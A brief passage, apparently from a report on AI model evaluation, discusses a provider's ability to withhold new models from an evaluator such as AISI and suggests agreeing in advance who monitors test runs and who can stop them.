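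Under any arrangement, the provider can refuse to supply its next model. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported in September that both companies might do this to AISI. An evaluator therefore has a practical reason to accept some monitoring even where no law requires it. Before testing begins, the evaluator should settle who will do the monitoring and who can stop a run.
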